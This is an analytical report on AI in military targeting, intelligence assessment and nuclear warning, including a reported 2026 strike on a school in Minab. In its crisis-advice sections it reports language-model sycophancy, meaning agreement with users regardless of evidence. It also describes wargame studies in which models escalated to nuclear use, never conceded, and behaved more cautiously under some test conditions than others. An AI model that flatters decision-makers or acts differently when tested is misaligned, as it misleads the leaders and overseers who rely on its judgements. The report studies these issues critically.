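| Well-known failure | Two coalition aircraft in 2003, three deaths | Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, 290 deaths |

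The Navy's approach didn't always make crews more careful about firing. A 1991 training manual told sailors to send friendly aircraft to look at a contact that gave no identification signal, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short. A crew that distrusted its equipment could therefore follow the manual and still shoot down an airliner.

The accident totals can't show which approach is safer. Three wrongly destroyed aircraft are too few for a statistical comparison, the two services faced different threats, and nobody has published how many aircraft each identified correctly. The comparison does show that services can give very similar machines very different amounts of authority. The Army and Navy made those choices through their default settings, staffing and drills, long before any crew had to judge a particular aircraft. An experiment that tests one person at a screen leaves out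 most of these influences.

### Has anyone measured deference in war?

In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, Shereshevsky argues that scholars of law and ethics too often assume that people will defer to AI targeting systems. He writes that they repeat the claim without battlefield evidence and overlook research on algorithm aversion, which suggests that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. He warns that the assumption may become conventional wisdom before anyone has established whether it is true.

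The evidence is thin. The Patriot incidents involved a missile-defence system, and the Israeli officers who described approving names generated by Lavender in seconds spoke anonymously. No public study has inserted known errors into a working target-recommendation system and counted how many its reviewers caught.

But the lack of such a study also limits the case against deference. Shereshevsky calls his experiment a single study with clear limitations. Its participants knew that researchers were watching and that nobody would die, and they hadn't spent months approving recommendations that were nearly always right. Their reluctance to approve AI-backed strikes gives reason to doubt that deference is universal, but it can't show how an exhausted reviewer behaves under a commander who wants more targets.

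Shereshevsky himself thinks deference to machines may not be the most serious danger. In a theoretical article with Yuval Shany, he argues that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and that armies have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike everything. In his example, human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Even if reviewers checked every target properly and rejected every mistake, the army could destroy far more than before without breaking the law. He leaves open whether, without such software, armies fighting a bitter urban war would destroy much less or would strike as many targets as their analysts could find.

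## AI in warning and crisis advice

A threat assessment is often harder to check than a claim about what a depot holds, because it concerns intent. An officer who doubts that the depot still holds shells can ask for a new photograph, and in the aircraft experiments the researchers knew the right answer. Whether a neighbouring army will attack, however, depends on what its leaders decide, and they may not have decided yet. If the army attacks, the answer comes too late to help. If a government takes precautions and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the warning was wrong or the precautions worked.

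Much of the evidence about intent is text, such as intercepted conversations, speeches and informants' reports. Language models can read far more of it than analysts can, which makes them attractive to intelligence agencies.

### Searching, summarising and drafting

Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for ministers, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned the Alan Turing Institute to study how AI might affect decisions at the top of government. Over seven months, Hughes, Carter and colleagues consulted 30 analysts and other officials and ran an exercise with 16 senior officials for the resulting report, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024).

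The analysts mainly wanted help with the volume of material. An analyst with a deadline reads only the sources that look most relevant. A language model could search the rest, summarise long documents, write a first draft of an assessment, or flag a source whose reporting has suddenly changed. One official imagined a system that would give each minister a digest of intelligence on the subjects that interested them. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that software for tasks such as transcription and research could save an analyst more than 45 days a year.

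They argue that refusing such tools is also risky, since important connections may lie in documents that nobody has read. The search for the 9/11 hijackers supports this. Software with access to every agency's files could have connected the facts about Mihdhar, though the rules on sharing information might have denied it that access too. Such software would have helped Israel less in 2023, because officers there had read the warnings and didn't believe them.

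Search tools can also narrow what analysts see. Hughes and colleagues compare this to searching one haystack repeatedly for a needle while ignoring the rest of the field. A model trained on past assessments may favour reports that fit them. In October 1973, such a system might well have labelled the Egyptian build-up an exercise, as Israeli analysts did.

### How a caveat gets lost

Suppose a country has moved three divisions to a neighbour's border and calls it an exercise. An analyst writes, "The exercise is likely cover for an attack. We have low confidence in this judgement, because our only report on the leaders' intentions comes from an untested informant." A language model condenses the day's forty papers and shortens this passage to "The exercise is likely cover for an attack, according to an informant." An aide then shortens the digest for a minister to "Informant: exercise is cover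 for attack." Neither the model nor the aide has invented anything, but their cuts leave the minister unaware that the judgement was uncertain and the informant untested.

The American rule that analysts must state likelihood and confidence in separate sentences may make this worse. It helps readers tell the two apart, but it also makes it easier for someone summarizing the report to keep the sentence on likelihood and cut the one on confidence.

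American officials dropped caveats when they turned the secret estimate on Iraq into a public paper. In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found that several key judgements on Iraq hadn't properly reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them. There is some evidence that language models drop caveats more often than people do. In a 2025 study, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they came from. The odds that a summary stated a finding too broadly were nearly five times higher for the models than for human writers, and most models overgeneralised even when the researchers asked for accuracy. Intelligence reports have their own conventions for expressing doubt, so the rate might differ for them.

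Some loss of detail is deliberate. Hughes and colleagues recommend that analysts reduce several technical measures of an AI system, such as its error rates and the origin of its training data, to two: how accurate it is and how consistent it has been. Analysts then combine these into one rating, which influences the words for likelihood and confidence that the minister reads. Ministers have little time and expect to take such ratings at face value.

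A single accuracy rating can hide how poorly a system performs in a crisis. Suppose two systems judge whether military movements are routine, and each is right 90 percent of the time overall. The first is equally accurate in calm periods and in crises. The second is right 95 percent of the time in calm periods but only 45 percent of the time in crises, which make up a tenth of its cases (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90). An analyst who checked whether each system's accuracy was consistent might notice the problem, but a minister who saw only the overall rating would trust both equally.

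Hughes and colleagues suggest putting a plain judgement first and offering technical detail to anyone who asks. This helps readers who know what to ask. But Britain's Covid-19 inquiry heard that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, had struggled with statistics and graphs, and some officials in the Turing exercise couldn't follow the technical discussion. Researchers are building systems that state their own uncertainty, and Dreslin and Baweja (2025), in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, consider how to design them so that analysts trust them to the right degree. Such a system could still mislead a minister if the next summary left out the uncertainty it had stated.

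### An adviser that agrees

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user, even when the user is wrong. It probably comes partly from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. People often like to hear that they are right. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants and showed that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering.

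Sycophancy in a model matters more when a leader's staff already hesitate to disagree. If a minister asks why a neighbouring country is preparing to attack, a sceptical analyst would first question whether it is, but a sycophantic model may accept the premise. The result resembles politicisation, although no analyst has distorted a judgement and the minister may not know that the wording of the question affected the answer.

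Bayes' rule shows how much a sycophantic adviser's agreement should raise a leader's confidence. Suppose a leader is 60 percent sure that an attack is coming and consults an independent adviser who is right 80 percent of the time. If the adviser agrees, the leader should become about 86 percent sure. Suppose instead that the adviser is a model that agrees regardless of the evidence half the time and gives an equally accurate independent answer the other half. Its agreement should raise the leader's confidence only to about 69 percent. If the model always agrees, the leader should remain at 60 percent. A leader who mistakes the model for an independent adviser will be too confident.

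In this example, the model disagrees half as often as the independent adviser, but its disagreement is equally informative because it disagrees only when it is answering independently. A leader should therefore pay close attention when a usually agreeable model objects, but can also easily reword the question until the model stops objecting.

One advantage a model has over a junior analyst is that it has no career to protect. Officials told Hughes and colleagues that AI could challenge assessments and offer alternative views. A model told to find faults in a plan may raise objections that a lieutenant would not voice. But someone has to give that instruction, and the leaders who most need to hear objections may be the least likely to ask for them.

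### Language models in the role of leaders

Most crisis experiments put the model in the leader's place. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had each of five language models control eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

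In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. They report that models and people agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggression depended partly on whether the researchers had them act out a discussion between players or just state the team's actions. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds and preferences, which makes them poor stand-ins for particular leaders.

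The models in both studies are now several generations old. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical interventions substantially reduced escalation in the game from an earlier study. Escalation in such games may therefore depend partly on how people set up the model.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and longer games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

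On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne numbered them for his analysis, with the first use of nuclear weapons at 450 and all-out war at 1,000, but the models received only the descriptions. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that pushed it one to three steps higher. The opponent saw the result but was not told that it was an accident.

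The table's first two columns leave out the games that models played against themselves. The other two include them, so each model appears 14 times.

| Model | Won, no deadline | Won, with deadline | Reached 450 or above | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Twice, both through accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once, deliberately |

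At least one side reached 450 in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but the count appears to include every action at or above 450. The actions at 850 and 950 are threats, so in some of these games nobody may have used a nuclear weapon.

Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, and the models chose none of them in roughly 650 actions, even when they were losing. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the opponent back down; it chose a lower level of action only a quarter of the time.

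The rules probably account for much of this. On each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that took these rules into account had good reason to escalate and little reason to concede. Payne also didn't run the same game with people, so we can't tell whether they would have conceded more.

The effect of deadlines is more worrying for anyone who wants to test a model before using it. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that its opponents learned to ignore it. It reached 450 in only one of six appearances in those games, but in all eight appearances with a deadline. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed, and 14 appearances is a small sample. Still, a ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have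 thought it much more cautious than it was.

The models also predicted that past restraint would continue, a mistake that intelligence analysts will recognise. In one game, GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear attack after 18 turns of restraint, and an accident turned the attack into all-out war. Gemini had forecast a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a nuclear strike, but still predicted only a threat. Israeli intelligence reasoned similarly in 1973, after three earlier Egyptian build-ups had not led to war. A language model might therefore reinforce an analyst's error about intent.

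### Leaders with a model as adviser

A model's decisions when it plays the leader don't show how a human leader would respond to its advice. A president might reject an aggressive recommendation, or never see it because staff had removed it. A cautious model could also make a crisis worse by persuading a leader that an attack was unlikely.

Public experiments on this second question are hard to find. The Turing Institute's exercise comes closest, though it tested an imaginary classification system, not a language model. Researchers gave the 16 senior British officials invented AI findings about a threat to an election and observed their decisions. The officials questioned these findings much more than they would normally question intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why, and they wanted confirmation from sources they could understand. They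 thought the findings could justify further investigation but not drastic action on their own. One participant felt they knew too little about AI to make a decision.

This suggests that senior officials don't automatically defer to AI, much as the Israeli experiment on approving strikes found. But the officials knew researchers were watching, they faced no real emergency, and nobody made the same decisions without AI for comparison. The study also dates from before officials had much experience with language models, and Hughes and colleagues expected people to demand less reassurance as AI became familiar.

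A better experiment would put teams of officials through the same crisis, some with a language model and some with only human advisers. Researchers could instruct some models to recommend escalation and others restraint, then measure how far each team's decisions moved. They could also test sycophancy by having each team's leader state a view at the start and checking how often the model contradicted it. The experiment would need many teams, and senior officials have little time to take part.

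### Warning of a nuclear attack

Errors about an opponent's intent would be most dangerous in nuclear warning, where leaders have only minutes. The main argument for using AI there is that it could leave them more of that time to think. Software could do the sensor checks made during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 in seconds, and might recognise sunlight on clouds or a faulty chip as a likely cause of an alarm.

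But if the software combined all the sensor readings into one recommendation, officers might lose the independent evidence that helped them catch those errors. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss whether better data would reduce the danger or just make escalation faster and harder to follow.

Developers would also have very little real data to train and test a warning system. No country has launched a nuclear missile attack on another. Test launches show how a single missile appears on satellite sensors, but there is no record of the sensor readings and intercepts that would precede a large attack. Developers have to simulate one, using their own assumptions about what the adversary would do. The historical record may also mislead them. Payne points out that every crisis between nuclear powers has ended without nuclear use, so leaders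 may look more restrained than they would be under greater pressure.

Testers can measure a warning system's false-alarm rate, but only slowly. If the system makes n independent checks without a false alarm, testers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 checks without a false alarm, or nearly three and a half years at one check an hour, and testers would have to start again after a major software update. The result would also apply mainly to peacetime, whereas leaders most need to know how often the system gives false alarms in a crisis. Nobody can measure how reliably the system detects real attacks, because none have occurred.

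AI might also make leaders feel that they have less time. Vaddi and McGuire consider whether AI could make submarines easier to find. Leaders who could no longer count on their submarines to survive a first strike would feel more pressure to launch before incoming missiles arrived.

These dangers may still be some way off in the United States. The researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that the Pentagon is giving nuclear operations lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They cite the cyber security of nuclear command systems as an example of continuing progress.

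### Promises to keep people in control

The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, endorsed the same principle.

Presidents Trump and Xi have since made broader statements. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for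 major military actions". Rediff also quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

Bessent didn't define a "major" action, and under his wording a person can be "involved" in a decision by approving a recommendation in seconds.

Other states want firmer rules. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, which called for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*. The Russian outlet reports that none of the nuclear-armed states supported the resolution, and that they objected to vague language that might restrict military development. It also reports that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France are discussing AI risks in closed consultations.

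Leaders may also see an advantage in giving up some control. Payne cites research by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more believable because people have less power to call them off. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built the Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, to help its forces retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders.

A promise that a person will decide on a launch also doesn't restrict the software that tells that person an attack has begun. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments need to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes safeguards proposed by two researchers. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants the United States and China to give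 only humans the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on each other's nuclear command systems, since the victim might not be able to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the term for very different levels of automation.

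Neither government has officially endorsed these proposals, and checking compliance would be difficult. Satellites that photograph missile silos can't show how much of a warning came from software. Pravda.Ru describes proposals to separate launch systems physically from networks that run AI, using equipment that lets data flow in only one direction and mechanical locks that take two people to open. Inspectors could check such equipment more easily than software, but only if governments let them near some of their most secret installations.

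## The strike on the school in Minab, February 2026

On Saturday 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The case resembles the invented ammunition depot because part of a military compound had become a civilian building, but the American target record still described it as military.

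The Pentagon began an internal inquiry in March, but there was no sign by early December that it had published the report. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, a long Army report that journalists obtained around then covers a different event, an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. Most of what is known about the American side of the Minab case therefore comes from unnamed officials. Bloomberg's account, carried by the Los Angeles Times, is the most detailed. Some of its sources took part in the inquiry, though they said they couldn't share everything. Officially, the Pentagon says only that the incident is under investigation, and a senior administration official added that the United States doesn't target civilians.

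### A record that nobody corrected

Satellite images show how the site changed, so this part doesn't depend on anonymous sources. The school and the base were in one compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News's summary of a CNN report of 7 July. The Los Angeles Times describes a 2018 image with brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. By 2024 a nearby clinic was also behind its own wall, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Reuters (2026) found archived copies of the school's website.

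Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that an American analyst detected the changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. According to Newser's summary of Semafor's reporting, sources said that analysts had missed the changes in the images, and had either overlooked the school or never entered it in American databases. Both accounts can be true, since one analyst may have seen what others missed. No public account says that a security compartment kept the analyst's note from the people who needed it.

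The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the database of potential targets. Officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used outdated DIA data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings and cited by The New York Times (2026). KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that the DIA referred CNN's questions about this to the Pentagon.

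Accounts differ on what the officers thought they were hitting. One person told the Washington Post that the building was on the target list as a factory. Another said an arms depot in the same area was a target, but didn't know whether the missile had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried both versions in March. Later reports say the building was recorded as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which ran the neighbouring naval base.

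Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, told Congress that the school stood on an active Revolutionary Guard missile base, according to *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. The satellite images contradict him if he meant that the school was still inside the base. But there was a base next door, and at least six missiles or bombs hit it precisely.

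### A thousand targets on the first day

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded a first strike overwhelming enough to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. According to Bloomberg's sources in the inquiry, this left staff less time to finalise targets. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Centcom's target list because it could threaten shipping in the Gulf.

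Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed sites such as the one in Minab largely unverified. This order made military sense because a missile launcher can move, unlike a naval base, but the use of a fixed building can still change. If only 1 percent of such sites changed use each year, about 10 percent of ten-year-old records would be wrong.

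Three unnamed sources told CNN that alerts in the Pentagon's own systems marked some Iranian target records as out of date and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the three said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. American officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

The commanders may have had an argument for going ahead. If the alerts covered a large share of the list, an alert on the Minab record would hardly have stood out. Dropping every stale target might also have left Iranian forces able to hit American ships and bases. But the commanders could also have postponed the doubtful fixed sites for a day, or asked someone to compare each with a recent satellite image.

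Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System under the site's old classification, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists, which had once taken hours, took several minutes. The officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information or inconsistencies, but the officials couldn't explain where this expectation came from.

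A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contracts don't promise.

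It isn't publicly known whether Maven displayed the alerts that CNN's sources described. If it did, the staff who expected it to flag old records were shown the warning. If the alerts appeared only in another program, someone who worked mainly in Maven could have taken the lack of an alert there as a sign that the record was current.

### From ten people to one

American forces used to have another check, teams of advisers that the Biden administration built up after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. The military had misidentified its target, and the teams were meant to prevent such mistakes. They mapped where civilians lived and worked near a target, assessed whether any were likely to be present, and suggested less dangerous ways to strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists these advisers and the use of multiple intelligence sources among several recent improvements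 in American targeting.

About 200 people once worked on this mission, according to ProPublica reporting summarised by Straight Arrow News. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff by about 90 percent. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that fewer than 20 remained and that Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Centcom later refilled a handful of the posts to help with the Iran campaign.

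Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to officials involved in the inquiry. They blamed the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews weren't mandatory but had become routine.

At ten minutes per site, one member of the old team would have needed about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks, to compare 1,000 targets with recent images. Ten people would have needed about 17 hours each, which is possible even in a rushed week if the images are ready and they have nothing else to do. The school's painted walls and play markings were visible from above, so a reviewer who looked would have had a fair chance of questioning the target. The officials were unsure whether a review would have been enough, and a commander who had already set aside one warning could have done so again.

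### The morning of the strike

Saturday is the start of the Iranian working week, so the children were in class. Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45. Parents were hurrying to the two-storey building to take their children home when it was hit.

Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawks struck the building and its grounds. Yeniçağ writes that the strikes on the school came 40 minutes apart, though no American official has confirmed this. If so, officers might have had time to look at the site again before the second missile, but no public account shows whether anyone was watching it.

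The reported death tolls differ, partly because most of the early ones came from the Iranian government. Iran's state broadcaster Press TV gave another figure in November, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik repeated in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026).

| Who gave the figure | Total dead | Children | Carried by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, early reports | At least 175 | "Many" | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
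| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, March | Not given | 150 pupils | Reuters |
| Iranian state media, from March | At least 182 | 168 | KSL |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 | Straight Arrow News |
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 | Los Angeles Times |
| Press TV, November | 168 | 123 | Sputnik |

State media first gave 168 as the number of children, with 14 teachers in addition, but Press TV later gave 168 as the total. Someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children. Press TV's later count of children matches Bloomberg's and is close to Amnesty's, so 120 to 123 children seems the most reliable figure, though these counts may share sources.

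Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, broke the 156 down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents who had come to collect their children, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician at the clinic and a teacher's unborn child, according to Iran's Mehr News Agency. Airwars has identified many of the victims by name and lists one boy, Amir Ali Jadavi, as still missing. His family said searchers had found only one of his shoes.

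### What Washington knew and what it admitted

Bloomberg's sources said some people at the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Publicly, claims circulated in the first days that Iran's own forces had hit the school. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026), published on 2 March, used open sources to reject those claims. Hürriyet Daily News reports that President Trump also blamed Iran at first, then said he wasn't certain, and then said he would accept the result of the military's inquiry. On 11 March several news organisations reported the inquiry's preliminary finding that American forces had hit the school by mistake.

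The military assesses the damage from a strike in up to three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, DIA analysts typically study all the relevant images and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. In a July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites three unnamed sources who said that the first two stages were complete within a week and pointed to US responsibility. By early July, nobody had ordered the third, which the military would almost always order straight after a strike this notable.

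One of those sources thought that leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when the agency's third-stage analysis of the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted the President and Hegseth later fired the agency's director. On this account, the firing helped explain why nobody ordered a review that might produce another unwelcome answer. A US official instead told Cohen that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two couldn't run at the same time. One of the unnamed sources disputed this.

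The inquiry's findings had little chance of preventing further mistakes because Centcom allowed only a handful of officers to see the interviews with the people involved in the strike. Commanders who could have learned from the interviews were still attacking Iran. An officer from outside Centcom submitted a report in April, according to members of Congress. The US official said the report had been delayed since then because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the military, which required further investigation.

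In July Trump told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. He accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused it, but also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

By October, Hegseth's advisers were telling Pentagon staff that the report would not be published until after the November elections at the earliest, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Members of both houses of Congress have tried to force its release through the annual defence bill. Stassis (2026) reports in *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* that the Senate's version would restrict Hegseth's travel money until his department releases certain information. The House committee's version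 would require the final report within 30 days of its completion. That deadline may achieve little by itself, because the Pentagon can keep describing the inquiry as ongoing.

### Negligence, or a war crime

In September the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It found that American forces had not taken every feasible step to check whether the building was a military target, and said the failure "went beyond negligence", the Los Angeles Times reports. The Pentagon declined to comment.

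That phrase matters because an honest mistake is generally not a war crime. If commanders knew that the record was unreliable and struck without checking it, as CNN's sources say, a prosecutor could argue that they consciously accepted the risk of hitting civilians. Courts disagree about whether that is enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The mission isn't a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal trial requires. The Pentagon's official record of what the commanders saw before they approved the target would help settle the matter.

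Amnesty International also called the strike unlawful, and said Iran's authorities should, where feasible, move civilians away from military sites. The school's position beside a naval base put the children at risk from even an accurate attack on the base, but the United States still had a duty to check what the building was.

Iran says it has begun legal action in the United States and four European countries and may take the case to the International Criminal Court, according to a Press TV report relayed by Sputnik. NDTV's *"Will Find You": Iran Threatens 2 US Officers Who "Ordered" Minab Attack* (2026) reports that in November Iran's embassy in South Africa posted "We will find you" above the names of two officers of the destroyer USS Spruance, whom it accuses of ordering the launch. Even if that ship fired the missiles, its crew would normally have known little or nothing about the state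 of the target record.

In Washington, blame has centred on Hegseth. In November, Massie introduced an impeachment resolution that held Hegseth responsible for the deaths at the school. It also accused him of removing more than 90 percent of the civilian-harm staff assigned to regional and other major commands, and of firing some of the most senior military lawyers (Mother Jones, *Hegseth will probably be impeached next year*, 2026). House Republicans sent the resolution to a committee by 211 votes to 204, which stalled it for now (Kime, *House Republicans sidestep effort to impeach Hegseth*, 2026). Democrats will control the House from January and could try again, but they lack the two-thirds Senate majority needed to remove him.

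### Did the strike need AI?

Semafor's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human mistakes along the targeting chain and rejected the idea of a rogue algorithm. Bloomberg's sources in the inquiry named overreliance on AI as one of several causes. These accounts conflict less than they seem to from the headlines, because relying on software without checking its data is a human mistake. A former CIA director told an NDTV conference that a person had made the decision, with AI helping in the targeting, but he qualified this with "I believe", and it isn't clear what he knew of the inquiry.

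The table considers each reported failure separately. Its answers are judgements based on the public accounts, and the unpublished report could change them.

| Failure | Role of AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The record still showed a military site | Would have happened anyway | The school had its own entrance by 2016, before Project Maven began |
| The 2019 note never reached the targeting database | Would have happened anyway | The two systems weren't connected |
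| Commanders set aside warnings about old data | Needed no AI, but perhaps likelier with it | The haste came from the order; a longer list leaves less time for each warning |
| Staff had to prepare a huge first day at short notice | Made likelier by AI | Fast software makes such an order look achievable |
| Staff spent minutes on lists that used to take hours | Made likelier by AI | Maven condensed the work |
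| Staff expected Maven to catch stale records | Needed AI, or similar software | Nobody expects a spreadsheet to question its own entries |
| No civilian-harm review took place | Would have happened anyway | Hegseth cut the teams, and planners left out the people who remained |

American forces have made a very similar mistake without AI. In May 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office but located it with outdated maps, and the databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead. It was the only target the CIA proposed in the campaign, so this kind of error doesn't require a long target list either.

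The Minab site may well have been on the first day's list even without Maven. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a priority, and the database listed the site as one of the Guard's facilities, so a targeteer working by hand from the same record would have had the same reason to choose it. But preparing about 1,000 targets before the 2003 invasion of Iraq reportedly took 50 to 100 people six months. A staff working at that pace couldn't have assembled a new list of that size in the last days of February. Commanders would have had to strike fewer targets at first or use lists prepared earlier, which could have contained the same error. A slower process would have given people more chances to notice the school, though analysts had already had about nine years to correct the record.

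The clearest contribution of AI is the expectation that Maven would catch stale data, which fits the missed-alert form of automation bias. Whether this expectation affected the strike is still uncertain, because the staff who held it had so little time that they might not have checked the site themselves even without it.

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but didn't say how many errors they missed or how many sound targets they flagged. Such a check could have helped at Minab if it had compared the record with recent images or had access to the analyst's note. According to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's systems had already marked the record as out of date, so the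 check would also have given commanders one more alert about it.

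## Procedures that protect disagreement and checking, and how well they work

Another warning about the target record for the Minab school would have made little difference unless somebody had been required to act on it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use many procedures to get objections raised and considered, from appointing an official critic to having analysts fill in a grid. Researchers have tested only a few of these, and one of the most widely taught did no better than letting analysts use their own methods.

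### Appointed critics and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whatever their own opinion. The role should suit armed forces, because a colonel who has asked a captain for objections can't easily punish the captain for raising them.

Experiments on civilians suggest that people benefit less from an assigned objection than from a sincere one, even when the words are the same. In a study described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two other people shared her preference for a low award. In some groups, a third person argued for a high award. Some participants believed that this person was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Both sets of participants read the same arguments, which the researchers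 had scripted.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier study the devil's advocate mostly prompted people to find more support for what they already thought. In their own experiment, a sincere dissenter helped more than any of three devil's advocates, judged by the quantity and quality of the solutions people proposed. The three were one whom the others knew to believe the assigned argument, one whom they knew to disbelieve it, and one whose real opinion they didn't know. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth suggests that a real opponent stimulates other people's thinking, and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

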